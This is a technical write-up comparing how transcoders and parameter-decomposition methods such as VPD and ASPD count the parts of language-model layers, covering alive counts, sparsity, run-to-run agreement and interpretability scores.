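None of these tests can compare the latents with the right answer, because nobody knows it for a standard language model. Korznikov and colleagues built their sparse models to get around this. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five blocks and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token. The neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with about the same prediction loss. An automated rater used descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would fire, and was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the ordinary model.

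Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the middle layer with exactly the right settings, 8,192 latents and eight active per token, so it could in principle have copied the layer perfectly. Its output error was only about 1 percent of the layer's variation. But when they paired each true neuron with its closest latent, the average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the write directions and 0.56 for the read directions. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The transcoder did better than a sparse autoencoder, which scored 0.46 on the write directions, but on average its latents were still far from the true neurons.

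The results also give no clear sign of the correct sparsity. Activating 16 latents instead of eight lowered the error and slightly improved the average match. Korznikov and colleagues kept the width at its true value, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra latents would improve the match or just split the neurons further.

A related experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to sparse transcoders. They trained new MLP layers, with the same gated design but no sparsity, to copy layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the full 10,240 neurons reproduced 73 percent of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7. A copy with an eighth as many neurons reproduced only 0.9 percent of the original ones, but it still reconstructed the layer's output well, explaining about 85 percent of the variation.

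Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a layer, by training an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer of 8,192. The smaller layer's error was about 8 percent of the variation. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of those combined about 150 sparse ones. The smaller layer therefore has more parts than neurons, which is close to what the superposition argument assumes, and here the parts are known. A transcoder trained on this layer could show whether the method recovers those parts, but Korznikov and colleagues do not report that experiment.

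### Counting the latents in use

In a test on web text, about 175,000 of the 262,000 latents in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder fired at least once. The number of latents in use after training is not clearly a better measure than the chosen width, because it also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 22 with two sets of training code, both with a width of 1 million and 64 latents active per token. In samples of about 200,000 tokens, 895,000 latents fired with one and 111,000 with the other.

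Both numbers are well above the layer's 10,240 neurons, but they can't both be the number of things the layer computes. A latent count above the neuron count shows that a transcoder can use that many directions when only a few may be active at once. This can happen even when the layer computes no more things than it has neurons, as in the example with two neurons and a hundred latents.

The number of latents is evidence of computation in superposition only if researchers can show that more latents than neurons correspond to separate computations in the layer. They could start with the recurring JumpReLU latents that don't match neurons, which are at least five times as numerous as the neurons. They would first need to rule out that these latents are memorised phrases or pieces of split features.

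## How is the number of weight subcomponents chosen, and how many are used?

In parameter decomposition, researchers also choose the initial number of subcomponents (the capacity), but they expect many to go unused. Extra transcoder latents nearly always get used, whereas VPD's training losses should leave unneeded subcomponents inactive, so that the alive count (the number still in use after training) depends on the network rather than on the capacity.

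### Choosing the capacity

Bushnaq and colleagues advise giving each matrix more subcomponents than it needs. At the end of a trial run, they average each subcomponent's causal importance over a batch of text and plot the averages on a logarithmic scale. The plot usually has a sharp drop, and subcomponents above it are alive while those below it are dead. In their experience, training works best when each matrix has more subcomponents than the true number, but no more than about twice as many. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, so in practice it means the number still alive at the end of the trial run.

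They found the average importance more useful than a count of the tokens on which a subcomponent has any importance, because dead subcomponents often show tiny, meaningless importance values. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.001 on one token in 10,000, and zero on the rest, has an average importance of 0.0000001. In the published run, a subcomponent counts as alive if its average is above 0.000001, so this one is dead.

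The capacities in the running example differ by matrix. Each block has two MLP matrices and four attention matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the attention layer takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

| Matrix | Capacity | Multiple of the maximum rank (768) | Multiple of the neuron count (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-projection | 3,072 | 4 | 1 |
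| Down-projection | 3,584 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Query | 512 | 0.7 | |
| Key | 512 | 0.7 | |
| Value | 1,024 | 1.3 | |
| Output | 1,024 | 1.3 | |

Each of the four blocks has a capacity of 9,728 subcomponents, for a total of 38,912. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 24 × 768 = 18,432, so the total capacity is overcomplete by a factor of 2.1. After training, 9,972 subcomponents were alive, about half the maximum combined rank. The capacity was 3.9 times the alive count, well outside the recommended factor of two. This may not have mattered much, since Bushnaq and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to this setting.

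In the main run, the capacity of the up-projection equaled the number of neurons, so the run could not have found more up-projection subcomponents than neurons, however many things the layer computes. It could have found at most 512 more down-projection subcomponents than neurons.

### Why splitting a subcomponent raises the loss

The main protection against feature splitting is the rule that unneeded subcomponents may be switched back on in any combination. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input unchanged. Two subcomponents are enough, one for each axis, and most inputs need both. Now suppose there are ten subcomponents instead, each reading and writing along its own direction, with the directions 18 degrees apart. If every input lies along one of these directions, a single subcomponent gives exactly the right output, so the number needed per token falls from two to one. A transcoder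 could benefit from a split like this.

However, the ten subcomponents together multiply the input by 5, while the original matrix multiplies it by 1. For the weights to sum to the original matrix, the decomposition also needs a counterweight that multiplies the input by −4. The output is then correct when everything is switched on or when only the important subcomponent is, but it is usually wrong in between. Suppose the input has length 1, and the masks leave the nine other subcomponents at half strength and the counterweight at 0.9. The important subcomponent contributes 1, the other nine contribute 2 in total, and the counterweight contributes −3.6, so the output is −0.6 instead of 1.

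The decomposition could pass the mask test by marking all ten subcomponents and the counterweight as important on every token. But the importance penalty would then be several times higher than for the original two subcomponents, so training should return to two. Bushnaq and colleagues give essentially this argument for why VPD avoids feature splitting in principle. The argument assumes that the training masks vary enough to expose the problem, and that the penalty is not so strong that training produces a bad reconstruction with fewer important subcomponents.

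### Why merging needs a separate penalty

The penalty on importance does not prevent the opposite mistake of merging two subcomponents that do different jobs. They can be merged whenever their sum still has rank one, for instance when both write in the same direction. The merged subcomponent is important on every token where either of the originals was. Total importance therefore stays the same if the originals were never needed together, and falls if they sometimes were, because one subcomponent now counts where two did before. Keeping them separate never lowers the penalty. The ping pong construction shows how far merging can go, with 64 circuits in eight rank-one parts.

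The penalty on frequent use is there to prevent this. If a subcomponent's importance is always 0 or 1, and it is important on $s$ tokens of a training batch, its combined penalty in the published run is proportional to

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,\log_2(1+s)$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty on importance, and the second grows slightly faster than $s$.

A training batch has 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. Suppose two subcomponents are each important on a different quarter of the tokens, 8,192 each. Each subcomponent has a penalty of about 8,192 × 7.5, so the total for both is about 122,880. If they were merged, the resulting subcomponent would be important on 16,384 tokens and have a penalty of about 16,384 × 8, or 131,072. Keeping them separate lowers the penalty by about 6 percent.

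The saving is small, and some overlap between the two jobs cancels it. By the same formula, the merged subcomponent has the lower penalty if more than about 12 percent of the tokens that need one job also need the other. For two jobs that each occur on only eight tokens per batch, the threshold is about 25 percent. The alive count therefore depends partly on the factor of ½, which Bushnaq and colleagues recommend as a starting point. They report that weighting the frequency penalty too lightly tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated jobs.

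They chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but description length also gives an argument for it. Storing a subcomponent's weights with limited precision introduces a small error each time the subcomponent is used. To keep the total error over a batch below a fixed limit, subcomponents used more often need more precise weights. If the error per use grows with the square of the rounding error in the weights, a subcomponent used 1,024 times as often needs five more bits per weight. The number of bits therefore grows with the logarithm of the frequency, and multiplying it by the frequency gives a penalty of roughly the form used.

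### What happens when the capacity changes

To test whether extra capacity leads to splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the capacity of the main run, from 19,456 to 155,648 subcomponents in total. Between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive in every run, and the number active per token and the reconstruction quality stayed about the same. If they scaled all the matrices equally, each up-projection in the largest run had 12,288 subcomponents, four times its number of neurons. The main run's limit of 3,072 per up-projection was therefore probably not what kept its alive count down.

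They compared this with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders whose dictionaries had about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. For both types, the number of alive latents rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size, with nearly all latents in use. They report the same stability for VPD and SPD in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories.

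Comparing write directions between runs tests whether the larger transcoders split latents rather than finding new ones. Two latents or subcomponents match if the cosine similarity of their write directions is above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent of the latents had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

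The 2.7 percent figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD several times from different random starting values, the write direction of a subcomponent had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with its closest counterpart in another run, so many subcomponents probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The stable number of alive subcomponents is better evidence, because widespread splitting would have raised it.

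The sweep's numbers don't match those of the main run, which had 9,972 alive subcomponents and is also the sweep's run at normal capacity. The sweep counts a subcomponent as alive if it activates at least once per million tokens. Because importance never exceeds 1, any subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million must have nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. If "activates" means having any importance above zero, the sweep's count should be at least as high as the main run's.

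One possible explanation is that the sweep counts only the MLP matrices, the only ones that transcoders replace. The attention matrices would then account for the other 3,000 to 3,500 of the 9,972 subcomponents, which is plausible. Another is that the sweep counts a subcomponent as active only if its importance exceeds some minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues use a minimum of 0.1 elsewhere, because smaller values add noise and have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

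The eight MLP matrices have a combined rank of at most 6,144, so if the 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents all belong to them, at least one MLP matrix has more alive subcomponents than its rank. If the subcomponents are spread over all 24 matrices, this need not be true of any MLP matrix. Either way, the total is far below the 24,576 subcomponents that would give each MLP matrix one per neuron.

### Alive counts in each block

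The main run's alive count varies greatly between blocks, which Bushnaq and colleagues number from 0.

| Block | Alive | Share of the maximum combined rank (4,608) | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

On a typical token, 205 subcomponents are active in the whole model, which is about 2 percent of those alive and fewer than nine per matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest comparing this number with the rank of the matrix, because a decomposition that needed hundreds of subcomponents per matrix on every token would hardly simplify anything. Some subcomponents are used far more often than others. In block 1, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 percent. Together they direct attention to the most recent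 tokens, which is useful almost everywhere.

These totals cover all six matrices in a block, so they only set upper limits for the MLP layer. Block 1 has the tightest limit. Its query, key, value and output matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 alive subcomponents, which leaves 462 of the block's 848 for the two MLP matrices. Each MLP matrix therefore has fewer alive subcomponents than its maximum rank of 768, and the two together have fewer than one for every six neurons.

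In the other blocks, an MLP matrix could have more than 768 alive subcomponents. If the MLP layer's share of the total is the same as in block 1, about 55 percent, each of its two matrices would have roughly 1,000 in block 0 and 950 in block 3. This is a rough guess, since there is no particular reason for the share to be constant.

It is much less likely that any MLP matrix in this model has more alive subcomponents than neurons. The capacity of every up-projection is too small for this, and in blocks 1 and 2 the total alive counts are too small for it to happen in either MLP matrix. It remains possible only for the down-projections of blocks 0 and 3, where a down-projection with 3,073 alive subcomponents would leave only 636 for the other five matrices in block 0 and 399 in block 3.

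Each MLP subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, and an MLP matrix has about 2.36 million weights, so more than 614 subcomponents take more numbers to specify than the matrix itself. If an MLP matrix has 1,000 alive subcomponents, its decomposition is therefore longer than the original matrix, and is simpler only in the sense that few subcomponents matter on each token. In block 1, the two MLP matrices average 231 alive subcomponents each, which take only about 38 percent as many numbers as the original weights.

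### Where the other weights are

An alive count below the rank seems to conflict with the requirement that the parts add up to the original matrix. The 462 subcomponents in block 1's MLP layer can't sum to two matrices of rank 768. The conflict is even clearer for the query matrix, because its 15 alive subcomponents sum to a matrix of rank at most 15, while trained matrices of this size usually have full rank or close to it.

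The rest of the weights must be in the dead subcomponents and the leftover matrix. The query matrix has a capacity of 512, so 497 of its subcomponents are dead. Even if all 512 contribute, their sum has a rank of at most 512, so if the query matrix has full rank, its leftover matrix must have a rank of at least 256. The MLP matrices have enough capacity for their subcomponents to add up to the original weights without any leftover.

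Training probably puts most of these unused weights in the dead subcomponents. A subcomponent that is never important adds nothing to the penalties on importance and frequency, however large its weights are, while weights in the leftover matrix have a separate penalty based on their squares. Bushnaq and colleagues give this penalty a coefficient of 10 million, and at the end of training it still accounts for about 24 of the total loss of 24.62. The average squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights is then 0.0000024, or a typical difference of about 0.0015 per weight.

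The leftover seems to have a small but not entirely negligible effect on the model's predictions. Removing only the leftover barely raises the prediction loss, but the original model had reached this higher loss after about 82 percent of its training compute.

The dead subcomponents in the language model differ from the spare ones in SPD's five-feature network, which shrank to almost nothing. They count as dead because the predictor marks them as unneeded on nearly every token. Many of them must still contain part of the original weights, unless the matrices are much closer to low rank than usual.

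A trained matrix can contain such weights for several reasons. Rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.001) has rank 2, but one subcomponent reproduces it almost exactly. Other weights may read directions in which the residual stream hardly varies, or write to directions that the rest of the model does not use. In all of these cases, a low alive count shows that the model uses only part of what its matrices could do.

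A less welcome possibility is that some of these weights contain rare knowledge. A subcomponent for a fact needed on one token in 10 million would have an average importance of at most 0.0000001, which is below the threshold for being alive. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so it would have needed such a fact about 5,000 times, perhaps often enough to learn it. VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens, where the fact would come up about 1,300 times. If VPD had learned many subcomponents for facts this rare, we would expect average importance to decline gradually instead of dropping sharply. But the weights could still contain such facts if VPD failed to learn subcomponents for them.

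### How reliable are the counts?

Block 1 has the lowest alive count, and Bushnaq and colleagues have doubts about its decomposition. They estimated how strongly the up-projection's subcomponents interact at the neurons from how often two of them drive the same neurons on the same tokens. Block 1 had particularly many strong interactions, which they say may be a further sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". One possible reason is that the subcomponents are too few and too broad, in which case the count of 462 for its MLP layer would be too low. The arithmetic gives its most definite result for this block, so that result should not be generalised to the others.

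The adversarial tests raise a doubt about the whole model, because the divergence from its original predictions keeps growing as the search gets longer.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues measured a divergence of about 67 when they set all of the model's weight matrices to zero. After 320 steps, the adversary causes 60 percent as much divergence without changing anything marked as fully important.

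The effect on the alive count depends on which parts the adversary exploits. Most alive subcomponents are unneeded on any given token. If the unneeded ones cause the damage, the predictor may be underestimating how many are needed per token, but the alive count could still be right. If the adversary mainly uses dead subcomponents or the leftover matrices, some weights that look unused do matter, and the alive count is too low. If the damage is only aligned interference, it affects neither count. Repeating the test with an adversary that can change only the dead subcomponents and the leftover matrices would help to tell these cases apart.

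Agreement between training runs is modest. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and several kinds of transcoder five times each, with different random starting values, then matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run.

| Parts compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
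| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's predictions | 0.44 |

VPD's subcomponents are far more consistent than chance would produce, but much less consistent than the latents of standard transcoders. The training objective explains at least part of this gap, since transcoders trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is, are slightly less consistent than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They think there may be a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

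The number of subcomponents can be reproducible even if the subcomponents themselves aren't. For example, the matrix $5I$ always needed two subcomponents, although their directions were arbitrary. If many subcomponents belong to groups like this, the count measures the number of dimensions the layer uses rather than the number of separate jobs it does. The sweep is consistent with this interpretation, since the alive count barely changed between runs although few individual subcomponents are likely to have stayed the same. But a fixed number of separate jobs, recovered imperfectly each time, would give similar results.

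The sweep also varied only the capacity, and other settings can change the count. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the strength of the importance penalty in the toy network with 100 features and 50 neurons. When the penalty was too strong, SPD split the down-projection into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, instead of 50, which is both the matrix's rank and the number of neurons. The network itself had not changed. The importance values also fell well below 1 and the reconstruction became poor, so researchers would have had reason to distrust the result.

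The team later traced most of this spurious splitting to SPD letting its importance values fall slightly below zero, which was meant to keep training from stalling. The masks could then be negative too, so the network sometimes subtracted a subcomponent instead of removing it. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. They kept the importance values at or above zero and changed only how the training signal passes through them, and the extra subcomponents largely disappeared.

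This fix removes one known source of inflated counts, but the weight of the importance penalty is still among the settings that need the most tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if the weight is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. A second sweep that varied this weight and the weight of the frequency penalty, while holding capacity fixed, would show how much of the alive count is due to these settings rather than the network.

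## How do the two counts compare on the same layer?

Bushnaq and colleagues trained both transcoders and VPD on the running example, so we can compare the two counts for a single MLP layer.

| | Parts before training | Multiple of maximum rank (768) | Multiple of neurons (3,072) | Weights per part | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 3,072 neurons | 4 | 1 | 1,536 | 4.7 million |
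| Small transcoder | about 4,000 latents | about 5 | 1.3 | 1,536 | about 6 million |
| Large transcoder | about 32,000 latents | about 42 | about 10.5 | 1,536 | about 50 million |
| VPD, up-projection | 3,072 subcomponents | 4 | 1 | 3,840 | 11.8 million |
| VPD, down-projection | 3,584 subcomponents | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3,840 | 13.8 million |

A latent has as many weights as a neuron, so a transcoder with 1.3 times as many latents as the layer has neurons also has about 1.3 times as many weights. A subcomponent has more weights than a neuron, so VPD starts with 25.6 million weights for the layer, 5.4 times the original number, even though it has only slightly more subcomponents per matrix than the layer has neurons.

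After training, nearly all latents are still in use, but most subcomponents are not. In block 1, the 462 subcomponents still alive in the MLP layer hold about 1.8 million weights, less than a third of the small transcoder's total. This count leaves out the importance predictor, a network of about 540 million parameters shared by all 24 matrices. The subcomponents exist without the predictor, but a sparse account of a new token requires running it to find which subcomponents matter there. By contrast, a latent's own read direction and offset largely determine when it is active.

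### Why there is no exchange rate

A transcoder latent corresponds to a whole route from the residual stream through the neurons and back, so it covers both of the MLP layer's matrices, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to only one. Many routes can share a subcomponent, so halving VPD's count does not reliably make it comparable to the number of latents. Halving would work if every up-projection subcomponent had one partner in the down-projection, but in the pairwise AND example the up-projection had 100 natural parts and the readout had 4,950, because each input feature took part in 99 ANDs.

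Bushnaq and colleagues do have a procedure for grouping subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, which would be closer to latents. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs to lower the cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of $k$. The other term stands for the length of the group's weights, and $\alpha$ sets how much that length counts.

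The resulting number of components depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 1$, merging two subcomponents that matter equally often lowers the cost if the second matters on more than about 13 percent of the tokens where the first does. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold is about 60 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents made sense without grouping and seldom grouped them, so they give no count of components per layer to compare with the number of latents.

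### Three ways to count active parts

The number of parts active on a token is easier to compare than the total, but as Goodfire points out, the methods still differ in what counts as one active part. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods in three ways: by active parts per matrix or transcoder, by active parts needed to reproduce one MLP layer's output, and by the number of weights in the active parts.

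Which method has the lower count can depend on whether we count VPD's active subcomponents per matrix or add them up across the layer. Suppose a token activates 16 latents in a transcoder and ten subcomponents in each of VPD's two MLP matrices. VPD's count is lower than the transcoder's if we use the 10 per matrix, but higher if we use the total of 20.

| Way of counting | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|
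| Per matrix or transcoder | 16 | 10 |
| Per MLP layer | 16 | 20 |
| Weights in active parts | 24,576 | 76,800 |

VPD looks sparser in the top row of the table but three times less sparse in the bottom row. The published average of 205 active subcomponents across 24 matrices comes to about 17 per MLP layer, if the MLP matrices are typical of the 24. Those 17 subcomponents have as many weights as 43 latents, which is within the range of 8 to 64 latents that Bushnaq and colleagues tried.

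The comparison also includes cross-layer transcoders. In this model, a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers happens to have 3,840 weights, the same number as an MLP subcomponent.

Replacing all four MLP layers at once raised the model's prediction loss less with VPD than with either type of transcoder at the same sparsity. Each method was trained with its usual objective. The result held for all three ways of counting, so VPD's advantage is not just a result of comparing counts of small parts with counts of large ones.

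However, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the training objectives favour VPD here. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which the test measures. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

The two sparsity scores differ in what they count as "active", as well as in the size of the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a subcomponent's causal importance from its activation, which is the input's dot product with $V_c$ times the length of $U_c$. A subcomponent can activate strongly on a token and still have no causal importance, because later parts of the model can suppress its effect. With superposition, they expect many more subcomponents to be active than causally important. The figure of 205 counts causally important subcomponents, while a transcoder's L0 counts activations.

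### When every method trains on the model's predictions

To remove the difference in objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the model's predictions. They trained some on clean inputs, as described earlier, some with error propagation, so that each transcoder received the errors of the ones before it, and some one layer at a time. They tested each kind under all three protocols.

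The table gives the rise in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD, keeping all subcomponents with an importance above zero.

| Trained with | Tested with error propagation | Tested with clean input | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | |
| Clean input | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | |
| One layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | | 0.13–0.19 |
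| VPD's own masks | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer does better when the transcoders are tested on the kind of input they were trained on. With clean input, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders fail with error propagation, and those trained with error propagation fail with clean input. Cross-layer transcoders follow the same pattern.

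The mismatch can inflate the latent count. Transcoders trained with error propagation learn to correct one another's errors. A latent that cancels an earlier transcoder's error lowers the loss and adds one to the count, even though the original layer has no corresponding computation. VPD is less prone to this because its masked model keeps the original nonlinearities and uses pieces of the original weights. Its training also removes random subsets of parts from random subsets of matrices, which roughly covers all three protocols.

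Transcoders trained one layer at a time are a better basis for counting. They do best in their own test, and inserting all four together raises the loss by less than a factor of eight, even comparing the extremes. That increase could come from small errors adding up, without any of the transcoders having learned a trick.

Keeping only VPD's important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the model's loss by 0.23. Doing the same to the eight MLP matrices alone should do less damage, but in this comparison it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy, which might come from different test text or a different treatment of the remaining matrices. If 0.23 is closer to the truth, VPD would tie with the 16-latent transcoders on the transcoders' own test, so the margin between the methods is unreliable.

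Two methods can have equal prediction loss and still reproduce different parts of a layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another version of VPD with an extra penalty for errors in the model's hidden activations. The activation error fell from 0.41 to 0.33, so ordinary VPD leaves out some of what the layers output. They regard this as acceptable because a perfect reconstruction would include superposition noise that has no effect on the model's output. A transcoder trained on its layer's output must either use latents to reproduce that noise or leave it as error.

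### Are the parts equally easy to interpret?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with intruder detection. They gave a language model several pieces of text that activate a part and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Parts score well if they respond to one recognisable kind of text, but the test does not show whether a part does what its examples suggest.

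VPD's subcomponents scored much better when an importance below 0.1 counted as inactive, a cutoff that raises the model's loss by only 0.01. With this cutoff, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the model's predictions. So training on predictions made transcoder latents less coherent, but VPD's subcomponents stayed coherent under the same kind of objective.

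Interpretability is therefore not a reason to prefer one count over the other. The same layer can be decomposed into a few hundred readable subcomponents or many thousands of readable latents. A broad category such as colour words can pass the intruder test, and so can each of its narrower pieces.

### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the two families are closer than they look. They write the output of a decomposed weight matrix as

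$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c} g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $v_c$ is the direction a part reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and the gate $g_c$ says whether the part is in use. In VPD, a separate network supplies the gates. Now suppose that a gate is 1 when $v_c\cdot x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$ is just $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_c\cdot x)$, and the formula becomes that of a transcoder without offsets. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, and call this version the PD Transcoder.

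The algebra is right, but it applies to a narrower case than the usual transcoder. The target $y$ in Cao and colleagues' formula is $Wx$, the output of a single matrix. An ordinary transcoder, like that of Dunefsky and colleagues, covers a whole MLP layer, so its latents don't decompose any single matrix. A PD Transcoder of the up-projection leaves the GELU in place and writes to the 3,072 neurons. Its parts have the same shape as subcomponents, and in the running example each has 3,840 weights, compared with 1,536 for a latent in an ordinary transcoder.

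The other difficulty is the requirement that the parts sum to the original weights. Nothing in the PD Transcoder's loss asks for this, and its gates can actually prevent it. Consider the smallest possible matrix, the number 1, which passes its input through unchanged. A ReLU blocks negative numbers, so a PD Transcoder needs two parts:

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

One part's read and write values are both 1, and the other's are both −1. Multiplying the two values gives 1 for each part, so the parts sum to 2, twice the original weight.

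The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Suppose the parts reproduce $W$ exactly on some input $x$ and also on $-x$. Every part with a nonzero reading is active on one of these inputs and inactive on the other. Written in terms of $x$, the two reconstructions are

$$\sum_{v_c\cdot x>0} u_c\,(v_c\cdot x) = Wx, \qquad \sum_{v_c\cdot x<0} u_c\,(v_c\cdot x) = Wx$$

and adding them gives

$$\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}x = 2Wx$$

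If this holds for every $x$, the parts sum to $2W$. Subtracting them from the weights therefore leaves $-W$, instead of the zero that a faithful set of parts would leave. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores offsets and BatchTopK, which turns off some parts with positive readings. Real inputs need not come in opposite pairs, either. Still, the calculation shows that an accurate PD Transcoder can fail the sum requirement by a wide margin, and that more training would not help.

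Cao and colleagues' main method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), avoids the doubling by separating the gate from the read direction. An encoder picks a small number of features from the model's residual stream, and each feature switches on one part of the weight matrix. A part can therefore be active even when its reading is negative. Training minimises the error in the matrix's output plus the error in rebuilding the residual stream from the same features, so each part comes with a feature that describes when it is active.

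ASPD does not require its parts to sum to the weights either, or to pass VPD's mask test, the two conditions that kept the number of parts down in the $5I$ example. Without them, ASPD can split features much as a transcoder can, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it sometimes does. In GPT-2 small, they found many parts that respond to a token following a name, but only a few seemed to matter. They found no part specific to the token after "John", and suggest that using more parts might reveal one. They treat the number of parts as a setting for the level of detail, as most researchers treat a transcoder's width.

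The alive count would not help here because ASPD, unlike VPD, has an extra loss term that revives parts that are no longer used.

### Equal counts on three larger models

Cao and colleagues gave ASPD, the PD Transcoder and VPD the same, very large number of parts on one matrix from each of three models. Every part is a rank-one piece of the matrix being decomposed, so the counts are in the same units.

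| Model | Matrix | Parts | Multiple of maximum rank | Weights in parts, relative to the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP up-projection, layer 0 | 24,576 | 32 | 40 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | MLP down-projection, layer 13 | 36,864 | 16 | 20 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | attention output, layer 17 | 36,864 | 9 | 18 times |

The GPT-2 count is eight times the number of neurons, and the Gemma count is four times the number. The Qwen matrix belongs to an attention layer, so it has no neurons to compare with.

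The target was an average of 32 active parts per token, and each method trained on 2 billion tokens. In the intruder test, the judge saw four examples of a part and one intruder, so chance accuracy is again 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importance below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
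| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with a local loss, ignoring importance below 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The local loss penalises errors in the matrix's own output, as ASPD's training does, in addition to errors in the final predictions.

On GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers are the same size as those in the running example, the results are consistent with those of Bushnaq and colleagues. With their recommended cutoff of 0.1, VPD scores almost the same as the PD Transcoder. On the larger models, VPD scores close to chance with or without the cutoff.

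VPD's parts on Gemma also resemble one another, so this run did not find 36,864 different things. Cao and colleagues measured how much the sets of tokens that activate each part overlap between pairs of parts. The overlap averaged 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD, where 1 would mean identical sets.

In another test, Cao and colleagues changed the weights. They used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to choose features of the matrix's output, then subtracted from the matrix the parts that most affected those features. On Qwen, subtracting ASPD's parts concentrated the change on a single chosen feature 6.7 times as well as subtracting random parts did. For VPD's parts the ratio was 0.9, no better than random. This shows that ASPD's parts are connected to the weights, even though they need not sum to them. However, the edits were imprecise, with only about 5 percent of the total change falling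 on the chosen feature.

### Did the large capacity cause VPD's low scores?

In the post announcing VPD, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), its developers said they thought parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but their runs used settings far from those the developers recommended.

Excess capacity is the most obvious possible explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues advise setting capacity to no more than about twice the true number of subcomponents. If the GPT-2 matrix needs roughly 1,000, as a similar matrix in the running example might, then its capacity of 24,576 is about 25 times what it needs. That is also twice the largest capacity per up-projection in their sweep, where the alive count stayed flat as capacity varied.

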